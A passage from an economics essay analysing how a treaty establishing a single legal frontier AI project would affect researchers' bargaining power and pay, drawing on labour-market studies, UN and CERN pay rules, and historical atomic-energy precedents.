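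Threatening to quit gives a researcher little bargaining power if they would be worse off leaving. Someone earning $1.2 million who threatens to leave for a $300,000 university post is probably bluffing, and an employer who knows this can ignore the threat. Even a researcher willing to accept an offer from an unsanctioned project could hardly show it to the sole legal project to back up a threat to leave.

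People can also be wrong about their alternatives. A researcher who mistakenly believes a hedge fund would pay $1 million may turn down $900,000 and regret it. One who doesn't know about a good job elsewhere may settle for too little. Both bargain based on the alternatives they think they have, even though they will have to rely on their real ones if the talks fail.

### Splitting the surplus

Let y be the researcher's value to the employer and b the outside option, both in millions of dollars a year. To keep things simple, assume that the researcher cares only about money, so b is also reservation pay. Any salary between b and y leaves both sides better off than parting. The amount they have to divide, y − b, is the surplus, and s is the researcher's share of it:

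pay = b + s(y − b)

Suppose y is 2.0 and the two sides split the surplus equally, so s is 0.5. If a rival laboratory offers 1.8, the surplus is 0.2 and the researcher's pay is 1.8 + 0.1, or 1.9. If the best alternative is a university post worth 0.3, the surplus is 1.7 and pay is 0.3 + 0.85, or 1.15. A treaty that removed the rival laboratory and left only the university would therefore cut this researcher's pay by 0.75 a year, even if the work were worth as much as before.

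The loss depends on s, as the same example shows with other values.

| Researcher's share of the surplus (s) | Pay with a rival offer of 1.8 | Pay with a university post worth 0.3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 0.15 |

The formula can also be written as pay = (1 − s)b + sy, so each dollar added to the outside option raises pay by 1 − s dollars. People who get a small share of the surplus therefore depend almost entirely on their outside options, while tough negotiators, who get most of it, lose little when those options disappear.

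Nobody has measured s for AI researchers. *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (Caldwell and Harmon, 2019) cites studies of how pay responds when a firm becomes more profitable. The response is small, which in simple bargaining models implies that workers capture 85 to 95 percent of any improvement in their outside option. That would put them near the top row of the table. Caldwell and Harmon's own results suggest that workers capture much less.

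Many employers post a fixed salary instead of negotiating. Suppose the project posts 1.25 for everyone. The researcher with an offer of 1.8 leaves, although the project would have gained by paying 1.9. The researcher with only the university post stays and earns 1.25, slightly more than bargaining would have given. A posted salary stops the employer from exploiting a particular person's weak position, but it also means people can't use a good alternative to raise their own pay, only to leave. The posted rate still depends on how many people have good alternatives, because that affects the elasticity in the markdown rule.

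In a different theory of bargaining, weak alternatives have no effect on pay. If the two sides make offers in turn, lose equally from delay and earn nothing until they agree, they would split the 2.0 evenly, at 1.0 each. A university post worth 0.3 would not change that, because no one would give up 1.0 to take it. The employer would have to match a rival offer of 1.8, but would not need to pay more. Game theorists call this the outside option principle. On this theory, the treaty would cut pay from 1.8 to 1.0, and improving the university post from 0.3 to 0.8 would not raise it.

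Under both theories, losing a rival laboratory would reduce researchers' pay. A modest fallback, such as a university job or a public stipend for researchers who leave, would help everyone who stays a little under the first theory, but under the second it would help only if it were better than what the project would pay anyway.

### Whether better alternatives raise pay

*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer, Young and Zweimüller, 2020) used four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria to test whether people earn more when being out of work becomes less painful. Pay rose by less than one cent for every extra dollar of benefits. If benefits were a worker's whole outside option and s were 0.5, the formula would predict 50 cents.

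Caldwell and Harmon looked at offers from other employers instead. The effect of these offers is hard to isolate because whatever improves a worker's alternatives usually makes the worker more valuable in the present job too. A surge in demand for programmers, for example, raises pay everywhere, whether or not anyone bargains. To avoid this problem, they studied news of vacancies. People often hear about jobs from former colleagues, and two employees doing the same work at the same firm have different former colleagues. They used monthly records of employees at Danish companies from 2008 to 2016 to measure hiring at the firms where each person's former colleagues now worked.

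Ten extra vacancies at those firms made a worker 15 percent more likely to change jobs that month, from a base of about 1 percent, and raised earnings by about $50 over the year. The $50 is small because it is an average over many people who did nothing with the news. Fewer than one in a hundred got a raise because of it. If all the gains went to those people, a full-time worker among them would have received about 11 percent more in base pay.

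In the Danish labour market, people who stayed with their employer gained roughly 20 percent as much as those who moved. They would have gained nothing if every firm simply posted a salary, and as much as movers if pay always followed the market. The effect for professionals was twice that for technicians and nearly five times that for the least skilled.

These are the most useful results for frontier researchers, whose skills are highly specialised. Caldwell and Harmon also built a model of the Danish labour market. In the model, halving the number of outside offers that employed people received significantly reduced wage growth. For highly skilled workers, more of the fall came from losing chances to bargain with their current employer, while for less skilled workers most of it came from changing jobs less often. A treaty would remove all lawful frontier offers from other employers but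 leave offers from outside the field, so its effect could be larger or smaller than the effect of halving all outside offers.

*Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, a study of people with two jobs, also finds differences by income. A raise in the second job improves a worker's alternative to the first. In the top quarter of earners, such raises led to higher pay in the first job and did not increase departures from it. In the bottom quarter, they led to more departures but no significant raise in the first job. Across all workers, bargaining had only a small effect.

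Much of the disagreement between the Austrian and Danish results comes from differences in the workers' alternatives. Few employees would give up a salary to live on benefits, so a higher benefit does not make the threat to quit much more believable. An offer from another firm does, especially if the employer can verify it. This fits the outside option principle better than the simple formula. The sample also matters, because most workers do not bargain individually and an average over all of them obscures the results for those who do.

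Some of the disagreement is about statistics. In *The Value of Outside Options*, Barrela (2026) found that when the other firms in a worker's market were 10 percent better, real wages were 3 percent higher on average. After allowing for shocks that hit the whole market at once, the relationship turned negative. Barrela reads this as a sign of strong markdowns and of employers delaying pay until later in a career. Whatever the explanation, a simple comparison of salaries in good and bad markets is poor evidence that outside offers cause raises.

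Researchers usually can't observe a worker's alternatives, so Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, built an index from where similar workers have jobs. A person probably has many options if people with the same skills, preferences and commuting costs work in many different kinds of job, and few options if those people cluster in a few. In German data, differences in options accounted for 20 percent of the earnings gap between men and women, mostly because of the implicit costs of commuting.

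An index like this could help a project's designers identify which specialists would be easiest to underpay. They would have to remove the banned jobs first, because today's employment records would count jobs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as alternatives even though the treaty had closed them. Location also matters, as the German result shows. If the project had one secure site, as the Consortium's designers want, a researcher whose family lived nearby would have different alternatives from one who had moved across the world.

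All this assumes that workers know what they could earn elsewhere, but most know little about it. In 2019, Jäger and Roth's team asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer, and compared the answers with the pay changes of former colleagues who had spent at least a short time unemployed after leaving. Workers expected a change of only about 1 percent where the real change would have been 10 percent. Most seemed to assume that other firms paid roughly what their own did, so employees of low-paying firms were too pessimistic. At a firm near the bottom quarter of the pay ranking, they underestimated their outside option by about 10 percentage points.

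In an online experiment, Jäger and colleagues told some people the average wage of similar workers. Those people revised their beliefs, and a rise of 10 percentage points in what someone thought they could earn elsewhere raised their stated probability of quitting by 2.6 percentage points. The experiment measured only intentions at the end of a survey, but it suggests that workers' ignorance of pay elsewhere gives employers some power over wages even when plenty of other jobs exist.

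Frontier researchers are probably better informed about pay elsewhere than the average German employee, since recruiters call them and newspapers print their colleagues' offers. A treaty would end the rival frontier offers that supply much of this information. People who had come from Anthropic would remember their old pay and might hold out for it. Jäger and colleagues cite several studies in which unemployed people set their reservation wage close to their last wage. New graduates would have no such memory and might take the project's pay scale as the going rate for their skills, even in outside jobs that would pay more.

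### Researchers who can afford not to work

Unlike the Austrian workers, who could not live well on benefits, many AI researchers could live well on their savings. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell shares worth $6.6 billion. Smalera (2026) reports in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that more than 600 people took part, selling an average of about $11 million each, and that about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million. OpenAI has since bought back about $7 billion more in shares from current and former staff, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

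Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 produced larger fortunes. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion in other forms of equity. The shares went on sale at $83. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) estimates that the staff's holdings were worth about $232 billion at that price, or $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

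Early hires raise that average considerably. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. Fore puts the number above $100 million at 400 or more. If the estimate of 2,800 is close, about half the workforce has more than $10 million on paper. Neither source separates researchers from recruiters or accountants.

Wealth can improve a researcher's outside option by making additional money worth less to them. The investment income on $20 million is not itself part of that option because, unlike a rival salary, the researcher keeps it after accepting the job. Someone with student loans might take a job they disliked for $500,000. With $20 million in the bank, the same person might prefer to stay at home unless the job paid $1.5 million. Not working would then be a credible outside option of 1.5, and with y at 2.0 and an equal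 split of the surplus, pay would be 1.75. Wealth can also raise s, since people who don't need next month's salary can wait longer for a better offer.

Wealth could have the opposite effect on people who love the work. Anthropic's seven founders are each worth about $20 billion, and one of them, Dario Amodei, still runs the company. A rich researcher who wants above all to work on the most capable systems might join the sole legal project for very little pay, while other rich researchers could be almost impossible to attract. In both groups, a change in salary would make less difference to whether people stayed. If the project offered everyone the same salary, the markdown rule implies that this low elasticity would let it pay less, provided that enough enthusiasts remained. Its secrecy rules and "lifestyle monitoring" might then drive out more people than its pay did.

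It is not yet clear how many would stop working. 宁明亮Seerning reports that Anthropic's staff were reluctant to sell when they had a chance in April 2026, which is evidence against a general rush to retire. But the company was valued at $350 billion then, and they may simply have expected the valuation to rise, as it did. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility of mass departures, but that was little more than two weeks ago, too recent to tell.

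Most of the new wealth is also not yet cash. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 results. Someone with a $10 million stake could have sold $1 million on the first day and will be able to sell another $3.5 million after the results. The remaining $5.5 million would still be exposed to later events, including a treaty. Researchers would be better placed to negotiate pay with the project if they had sold their stock before a treaty.

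Anthropic interviewers reportedly ask job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fortune China, 2026). One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy.

Shares that employees have not yet earned discourage them from leaving. According to 宁明亮Seerning, top researchers often sign four-year contracts, and some must repay part of a signing payment if they leave early. Suppose a researcher has a rival offer worth 1.8 but would forfeit 0.5 by accepting it. The outside option is then worth only 1.3, and with an equal split, pay falls from 1.9 to 1.65. A public project without shares would lack this hold on its staff unless it offered deferred cash or pensions instead.

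### AI systems as the employer's alternative

The employer has an outside option too. If a researcher refuses its offer, it can hire someone else, leave the work undone or, increasingly, give it to AI systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's latest figures. Without human help, the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

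Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share of the work does not mean that Anthropic could dismiss 26 percent of its researchers. The evaluation group METR, which had unusual access to the company, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A researcher negotiating from outside the company would find it hard to tell how easily AI could replace them.

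The employer's alternative changes the bargaining formula. Let d be what the employer would gain by using AI systems instead of the researcher, after paying for the compute. Hiring the researcher now adds only y − d, so:

pay = b + s(y − d − b)

With y at 2.0, the university post worth 0.3 and an equal split, pay was 1.15 when the employer had no substitute for the researcher. If AI systems could provide 1.0 of the value, pay would fall to 0.65. If they could provide more than 1.7, no salary would be acceptable to both sides, and the researcher would go to the university.

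An employer gains this advantage only if the AI systems replace the researcher. If the researcher directs them, they may raise y instead. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, more than four times the $1.28 million annual cost of an average Anthropic employee. An employer willing to spend so much on one person's agents presumably thinks that person uses them well. Replacing people with agents would also be expensive, although the price of a given amount of AI work may fall.

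In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes work that needed much less direction. A system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. It had a complete proof by the third day, and a computer program checked every step. AI can more easily replace people on work like this, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to check whether someone chose the right one of several expensive training runs, because the other runs never happen. People with a record of choosing well may keep their bargaining power longer than those who monitor runs or write routine code.

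A few researchers could gain a great deal. Suppose ten researchers each add 2.0 to a training run worth 20. AI systems then learn to do nine of the jobs, but without the tenth researcher the run would be worth only 8. That researcher is now worth 12 to the employer. With an outside option of 0.3 and an equal split of the surplus, their pay would rise from 1.15 to 6.15. This kind of gain can be called a bottleneck premium, because it goes to whoever does the job that limits the process and disappears when a different job becomes the limit.

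The tenth researcher can get 6.15 only if nobody else can do the job. If one of the nine displaced colleagues could do it equally well and would accept 0.5, the employer could keep 11.5 of the 12 without the tenth researcher. Hiring the tenth researcher would then add only 0.5, and the formula gives pay of 0.4. The automation that made the last job so important would also have displaced people who wanted it.

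If another laboratory needed the same irreplaceable person and would pay 10, the outside option would be 10 and pay would reach 11. With only one legal project, pay would stay at 6.15, or fall to whatever salary the project posted if it could credibly refuse to negotiate. That might be hard when a whole training run depended on the person. If David Luan was right that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant compute budget, the project could face this problem with many of its staff.

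A sole legal project might also choose to automate less than companies do. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. A project without rivals would be under less pressure to build such AI, and its founders might forbid it as too dangerous. Human researchers would then remain more valuable. Instead of automating their work, the project would have good reason to train deputies for its most essential staff. A company that trains a deputy today may lose that person to a competitor within months, but the only lawful frontier employer would not have to worry about that.

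## Setting pay when nobody else may bid

The bargaining formulas give a range of salaries that both sides could accept, but a public body with thousands of employees normally sets pay by a rule instead of negotiating with each of them. International organisations usually tie pay to what other employers offer. A sole legal project could copy such a rule from the United Nations or CERN, but its members would have outlawed the employers whose offers matter most to frontier researchers.

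### Matching the best-paid civil service

The United Nations bases its professional staff's pay on that of the best-paid national civil service in the world, a rule known as the Noblemaire principle. Georges Noblemaire chaired the committee that recommended it to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, when the British Empire paid its officials the most. In *Are UN staff actually overpaid?*, casquebleu quotes the League's reasoning that lower salaries would have kept it from recruiting Britons of the required standing, or any Americans if the United States had joined. The pay scale was meant to avoid shutting out citizens of rich countries, not to measure what the work was worth.

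The UN has compared its pay with that of the US federal civil service since 1945. The International Civil Service Commission runs the comparison. According to ICSC (2026), UN officials should take home 10 to 20 percent more than American federal civil servants after adjusting for the cost of living, with a target of 15 percent. If rising prices in New York would push the gap above 17 percent, the Commission limits pay there to keep the gap at 17 percent, and staff in other cities then lose purchasing power too.

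The gap is now 17 percent. The governments that pay the salaries can still change how generous the formula is, and the General Assembly, where they sit, has asked for options with a lower target. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to report on those options in 2028 and to freeze net pay in New York until the end of that year. FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* reports that a federation of UN staff associations objected that organisations needed the current margin to attract and keep people.

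This formula would still work under a ban on private frontier research, because civil services would still exist, but the salary it produced would have little to do with AI. Suppose the best-paid federal AI specialist earned $250,000. Adding 17 percent gives $292,500, less than a quarter of the $1.28 million that the average Anthropic employee costs. Governments could raise the benchmark by paying their own specialists more, but the same governments would be funding the project, so they would control both sides of the comparison.

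The UN has kept the principle partly because the Commission found no acceptable alternative when it reviewed the whole pay system in 1976, according to UN CEB's *Base salary scales for Professional and higher categories*.

### CERN's review of private employers

CERN recruits mainly from private companies and compares its pay with theirs. CERN's *Annex A1* (2016) requires a review every five years, and the *2021 5YR Staff salary review FAQ* describes how the 2021 review worked. CERN first checked where it had recruited its staff over the previous five years and found that most came from the high-technology sector. A consultancy attached to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then identified Switzerland and Germany as the member countries with the best-paying high-technology companies.

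For 17 typical jobs in the higher grades, the consultants compared the middle of CERN's salary range with pay for equivalent work in those two countries. They used pay after tax, counted private-sector bonuses and adjusted for the cost of living in Geneva. CERN measured itself against the 75th percentile, the salary that a quarter of comparable private employees exceed. For the lowest grades, it used the median salary at local companies.

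CERN's pay was competitive for most technical jobs, but Swiss companies consistently paid computing specialists more. At director level, pay in the Swiss market was up to 29 percent higher.

The CERN Council decides pay after managers draft proposals, discuss them with the staff association and put them to representatives of the member states. CERN has told its staff that its rules allow the Council to consider the budget as well as survey findings. CERN Staff Association's *CERN’s Five-Yearly Review* says that the surveys found gaps of around 41 percent in 2010, 31 percent in 2015 and 9 percent in 2021, and that no review led to a general catch-up rise. The association takes part in the negotiations and has reason to stress the gaps, but it concedes that changes in method probably account for much of the narrowing. CERN agrees that new job definitions make the two latest surveys hard to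 compare.

If a sole legal project adopted this procedure, its first review might still find that most of its staff had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But those companies could no longer lawfully employ anyone for frontier research, so the consultants would have no current salaries for that work to collect from them. By the second review, most of the past five years' recruits might have come straight from universities, and the consultants would survey the jobs those graduates could have taken instead. The benchmark would move from what rival laboratories used to offer towards what a researcher could earn outside the field, without anyone deciding to cut pay.

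Even before a ban, CERN's definition of private pay would also have missed much of what frontier companies offer, because it covers salary and bonuses and does not mention equity. At OpenAI's London office, a survey using that definition would have counted only about a third of the cost of the average employee.

### A scale with exceptions

Many public employers keep a common pay scale and add a supplement for scarce skills. Typically, a manager reports that a post has stayed empty or that people keep leaving. The employer checks what others pay for the same skill, adds enough to close the gap and reviews the supplement after a few years.

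A sole legal project would have no lawful rivals whose pay for frontier skills it could compare with its own, but it would still have its own records of recruitment and resignations. CERN, for instance, reports that between 2016 and 2019 candidates refused 5.1 percent of its offers, that it had to advertise 6.9 percent of posts again, and that 70 staff resigned. Low numbers like these are reassuring for an ordinary employer, but for a sole employer they could mean either that staff thought the pay was fair or that they had nowhere better to go.

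The project might get better evidence by letting team leaders trade computing time for staff. If a leader would give up $2.0 million of computing time to gain one more researcher paid $1.25 million, that researcher is worth more to the team than the project pays. The sole employer in the invented market described earlier was in the same position when it stopped hiring at 1,500 people. Leaders would have to actually give up the computing time, since otherwise they could exaggerate their need without losing anything.

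This method would show how far pay had fallen below value, but it would not require anyone to close the gap. If the project had a staff union or an arbitrator, either could use the figure.

### Which comparators would remain

The most similar jobs left for comparing pay would be in permitted AI work, and hedge funds would compete for some of the same people. Matching the salaries at both would stop researchers from leaving for money, but it would not ensure that they were paid what they added to the project, because those salaries reflect only what researchers could lawfully earn elsewhere.

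A treaty would also change pay in permitted AI work. Researchers displaced by the ban would apply for those jobs, and companies would no longer need to keep staff from leaving for frontier laboratories. Both changes would tend to lower salaries, although new investment in permitted products could offset this. A large project might even influence the market pay it uses as a benchmark. Staiger and colleagues found that when veterans' hospitals changed their pay, nearby hospitals did too. Companies near the project might likewise keep salaries low because the project did, and its pay would then match the market in its next survey.

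Another option is to start from what researchers earned just before the treaty and raise the figure each year in line with, say, pay across the technology industry. This would use prices from a real market, but it would also preserve whatever part of today's pay reflects rivalry between laboratories. In the earlier example with defensive bidding, the scale would start at 1.7 instead of 1.5. The starting figure would also become less relevant over time. If AI systems took over most routine research, a scale based on 2026 salaries could overpay people in disappearing jobs and underpay the few who had become indispensable.

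Laboratories in states outside the treaty might keep paying market rates for the same skills. Those rates would be the most accurate benchmark but also the hardest to use politically, because the project's members would have to copy the salaries of unsanctioned projects they were trying to shut down.

### Nurses' pay and hospital deaths

A pay scale that is about right on average can still do harm. Propper and Van Reenen (2010), in *Can pay regulation kill?*, studied English hospitals when nurses earned nearly the same everywhere, although other work paid much more in London than in cities such as Newcastle. One review body set pay for more than 250,000 nurses in the National Health Service, which employed most of the country's nurses. Those who wanted better pay therefore often had to leave the profession or work through an agency.

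Propper and Van Reenen's (2008) summary of the research, which has the same title, describes how they followed more than 100 hospitals for six years. They used the wages of women in nearby private-sector jobs to measure nurses' outside options, and compared changes in those wages with changes in each hospital's performance. Following the same hospitals over time guards against the possibility that London hospitals had always differed from northern ones for other reasons. Their main measure of quality was how many patients died after an emergency admission for a heart attack.

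When outside wages were 10 percent higher, the death rate was 7 percent higher. This is a relative change, so 20 deaths in every 100 such patients would become about 21.4. The 2008 version of the study put the effect at 5 percent.

Staffing is the likely reason. Where outside pay was high, hospitals had more vacancies, higher turnover and fewer qualified nurses, and treated fewer patients per staff member. They also relied more on agency nurses, whom they could pay above the national scale. Agency nurses often had less experience and knew the hospital less well, and hospitals that used more of them had higher death rates.

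The study was not a randomised experiment, so a booming local economy could have affected hospitals in other ways. But Propper and Van Reenen found no similar decline at private firms, which could adjust their wages to local conditions. Patients in high-wage areas were also generally healthier, which should have made deaths there less common.

At a sole legal project, outside options would vary by skill as well as by place. A security engineer or a specialist in running data centres could probably move to a well-paid job at a bank. Someone who could only train the very largest models might have no comparable lawful job. If the project used a uniform pay scale, it would tend to lose the security engineer and keep the model trainer, even if it underpaid both. Its founders could see that they still had all their famous researchers and conclude that the scale was working, while the people who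 protected the models from theft were leaving.

The project might then fill the gaps with consultants on higher rates, much as hospitals used agency nurses. Temporary staff would be a particular problem for an organisation that wanted to vet everyone closely and keep its methods secret.

### Whether low pay selects for dedication

Some might favor a modest pay scale because people who accept less than they could earn elsewhere presumably care about the work. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about recruits who join Anthropic for the money, and founders of a safety project might worry more. Others would argue that low pay drives away the most able people first, because they have the best alternatives.

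Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested how advertised pay affects recruitment when Mexico's government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 of the 106 recruitment sites, chosen at random, advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500), and the other 41 advertised 3,750. Applicants sat a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and commitment to public service.

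The higher wage attracted people who had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test, a modest but useful difference. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, the opposite of what people who argue for low pay would expect.

The researchers then offered jobs to randomly chosen eligible applicants. About 43 percent of those offered the low wage accepted, compared with 58 percent of those offered the high wage. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated a labour supply elasticity of around 2, which suggests that the government had some monopsony power.

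Higher pay also made up for unattractive conditions. At the low wage, each extra ten kilometres between home and work lowered the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, but distance made almost no difference at the high wage. A project that wanted researchers to move to a remote site and accept "lifestyle monitoring" might similarly have to pay them more.

The Mexican study did not follow the recruits into the job, so it could not show whether those with higher scores did better work. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits into the job in Zambia, where the government was hiring health workers for remote villages in 2010. Posters in some districts offered the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and described promotion to better-paid posts such as nurse or doctor. Posters in other districts appealed to people who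 wanted to serve their community. Neither mentioned salary, so the study tested the effect of career prospects rather than pay.

Everyone hired received the same information about careers and then trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should have come from who had applied, not from different rewards on the job.

The career posters attracted applicants who were on average more able and less concerned with helping others. But the selection panels mostly hired the most able applicants, and among them concern for others was equally high in both groups. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 percent. These results required very few actual promotions, since by 2019 only 5 of the 307 health workers had applied for higher training.

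Ashraf and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Suppose a job pays $0.6 million a year. Someone who could earn $1 million elsewhere will apply only if they value the good they would do at $0.4 million a year or more. Someone who could earn only $0.5 million will apply even if they don't care about the work. Low pay therefore screens able people for dedication but hardly screens anyone else. An employer that picks applicants at random may have to choose between talent and dedication, but one that picks the ablest applicants need not.

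However, Ashraf and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deserranno in which expecting higher earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates from applying to a charity. That job combined health work with selling products, so a promise of good earnings may have made it look commercial. The jobs in all these studies paid no more than roughly a few hundred dollars a month. The studies give reason to doubt that low pay reliably selects for dedication, but they cannot show what would happen if a researcher's pay fell from $1.5 million to $500,000.

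The mechanism that made the ablest Zambian applicants dedicated depends on able people having better alternatives, so it would be weaker if only one project were legal. If a ban cut a top researcher's best lawful alternative from 1.5 to 0.5, that person might apply for a job at 0.6 without any interest in safety. Low pay would then be a poor test of dedication among the ablest researchers, whose dedication matters most. Low pay could also favour people who love building powerful systems, which is not the kind of dedication the founders would want. The project would do better to pay enough to attract many candidates and examine their motives directly, though clever applicants can learn what to say in an interview.

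### Compute, reputation and legitimacy

The project's advocates expect researchers to join for reasons other than pay. Hausenloy and colleagues count on exclusive resources and reputation, among other things, and cite CERN as a precedent. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill adds that the best Americans would be more willing to accept arduous security if the project were international, and that its larger training runs would attract companies. Neither paper gives evidence on how many researchers would accept lower pay in exchange for these benefits.

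CERN's experience gives the idea some support. In 2020 more than 20,000 people applied for its 135 staff posts, although it paid computing specialists less than Swiss companies did. But those applicants may not have included the few people with the best alternatives. CERN also says that candidates are put off because the average recruit, who is 34 and likely to have a family, may have to give up a permanent job for a five-year contract in another country. The Consortium's single site could put people off in the same way, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers do not strictly need to work in one place.

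Exclusive access to compute would attract researchers only if they could use it. MacAskill's project might satisfy someone who wanted to work on the largest models, but the Consortium's rule against building further without proof of safety could leave its researchers with enormous computing clusters and little permission to run them. Their reputations could also suffer, because the Consortium would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists in member states, and their peers might never see some of their work.

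Some researchers might take a large pay cut to work for a body they saw as legitimate because it answered to several democracies instead of to shareholders. Others would presumably refuse to join because of the risk that power would be concentrated and abused, which MacAskill lists among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated companies.

Even if these attractions worked, they would not protect researchers' pay. Suppose a researcher could earn $800,000 a year in permitted AI work and would give up $400,000 of it for access to frontier compute. Today OpenAI and Anthropic both offer that access, so neither can cut pay much in exchange. A sole legal project could offer $400,000 and still hire the researcher. It could pay even less to researchers who valued the access more.

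The planners of an earlier international monopoly also worried about attracting scientists. In 1946 a board of five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, including uranium mining and plutonium production. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

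The board thought that an authority that only inspected others would soon fall behind, and that its staff would not know enough to recognise a new danger or a new way of evading the rules. It would also struggle to recruit and keep staff, because "a mere policing, inspecting or suppressing function would neither attract nor hold them". The board concluded that the authority had to design reactors and develop the technology itself. It expected the work to attract staff, and the passage does not discuss salaries.

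The governments never created the authority, so nobody learned whether interesting work would have been enough. If the Consortium paused development for years while it looked for a proof of safety, it would come to resemble the inspectorate that Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought scientists would avoid. Founders who wanted to slow AI down might have to choose between giving researchers ambitious work and paying them more to do without it. But some safety research is ambitious, and people who already do it at Anthropic or Google might not see a pause in training as a loss.

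### One project with several employers

A single legal project could have several employers. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American bomb programme in 1947, owned its laboratories and hired contractors to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the University of Chicago ran Argonne, and the chemical company Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge. The scientists worked for the contractors, so federal civil-service pay grades did not apply to them. A sole legal AI project could likewise use contractors to avoid a pay formula like the UN's.

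Separate laboratories can still share an employer. In 1952 the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, which competed with Los Alamos over bomb designs. The University of California ran both, so a physicist who moved between them kept the same employer. The Consortium's designers allow for a network of laboratories, which could be run the same way.

MacAskill's plan would let companies bid against each other for researchers if the project chose two or more companies. The project would lose some control over who knew what, compared with employing researchers directly, and would have to pay for two sets of managers. How much researchers gained in pay would depend on the contract.

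If the project reimbursed contractors for salaries without a limit, each contractor could offer almost anything and charge it to the member states. The funder would therefore probably cap the salaries it would reimburse. In the invented market, two contractors that competed hard would push pay to 1.5 and hire 2,000 researchers between them. If the funder reimbursed no more than 1.25 and the contractors added no money of their own, both would offer 1.25 and hire only 1,500 between them, the same outcome as with a sole employer that posts one rate. The contractors could still compete by offering better projects or more pleasant managers.

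A funder can achieve the same result without mentioning individual salaries. If it gives the contractors a total of 1,875 for pay and each tries to hire as many people as possible, they will again hire 1,500 researchers at 1.25. With 3,000, they would hire 2,000 at 1.5. The contractors still compete over who gets which researchers, but average pay depends on the size of the total budget. A few stars could still earn much more than the average, because each contractor could offer them money that would otherwise go to their colleagues.

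Pay would be harder to cap if contractors were paid for results. A company that received a large payment for reaching a research goal first would have reason to spend its own funds on the people most likely to get it there. Researchers could then earn something closer to their value. But contractors would also have reason to rush, and to hire people just to keep them from other contractors, which would recreate inside the project some of the racing that the founders had set it up to stop.

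Under the draft treaty in the Forethought paper, the project would own the models and other intellectual property that its contractors produced. Transferring the commercial rights to a company would require the same double majority as choosing a contractor. Unless a company received those rights, the value of its shares would depend on its fees and permitted products rather than future profits from frontier models, so its researchers' equity would probably be worth much less than it is today.

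But common ownership would remove one reason for restricting moves. Companies usually defend non-compete clauses by saying that a departing employee may take valuable secrets to a rival. If the project owned everything that both contractors knew, a researcher who left Anthropic for OpenAI would take nothing that belonged to Anthropic alone. The project might still block the move for security, since it would want as few people as possible to know the whole system. Whether researchers could use a second contractor to bargain for better pay would then depend as much on whether the security office allowed moves as on the number of contracts.

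## Leaving for universities, finance and permitted AI work

A researcher who disliked the project's pay or its security office could still leave frontier AI development. The lawful alternatives would be university posts, permitted AI work, quantitative finance (trading with mathematical models), other sciences and retirement. Under the bargaining formula, the project would have to pay more if these alternatives were better. The treaty's limits on AI research outside the project would determine how good some of them were.

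### University posts

Universities pay AI researchers far less than companies do. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings at the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. These figures are in 2015 dollars, and the 2021 university figure is equivalent to more than $500,000 at today's prices.

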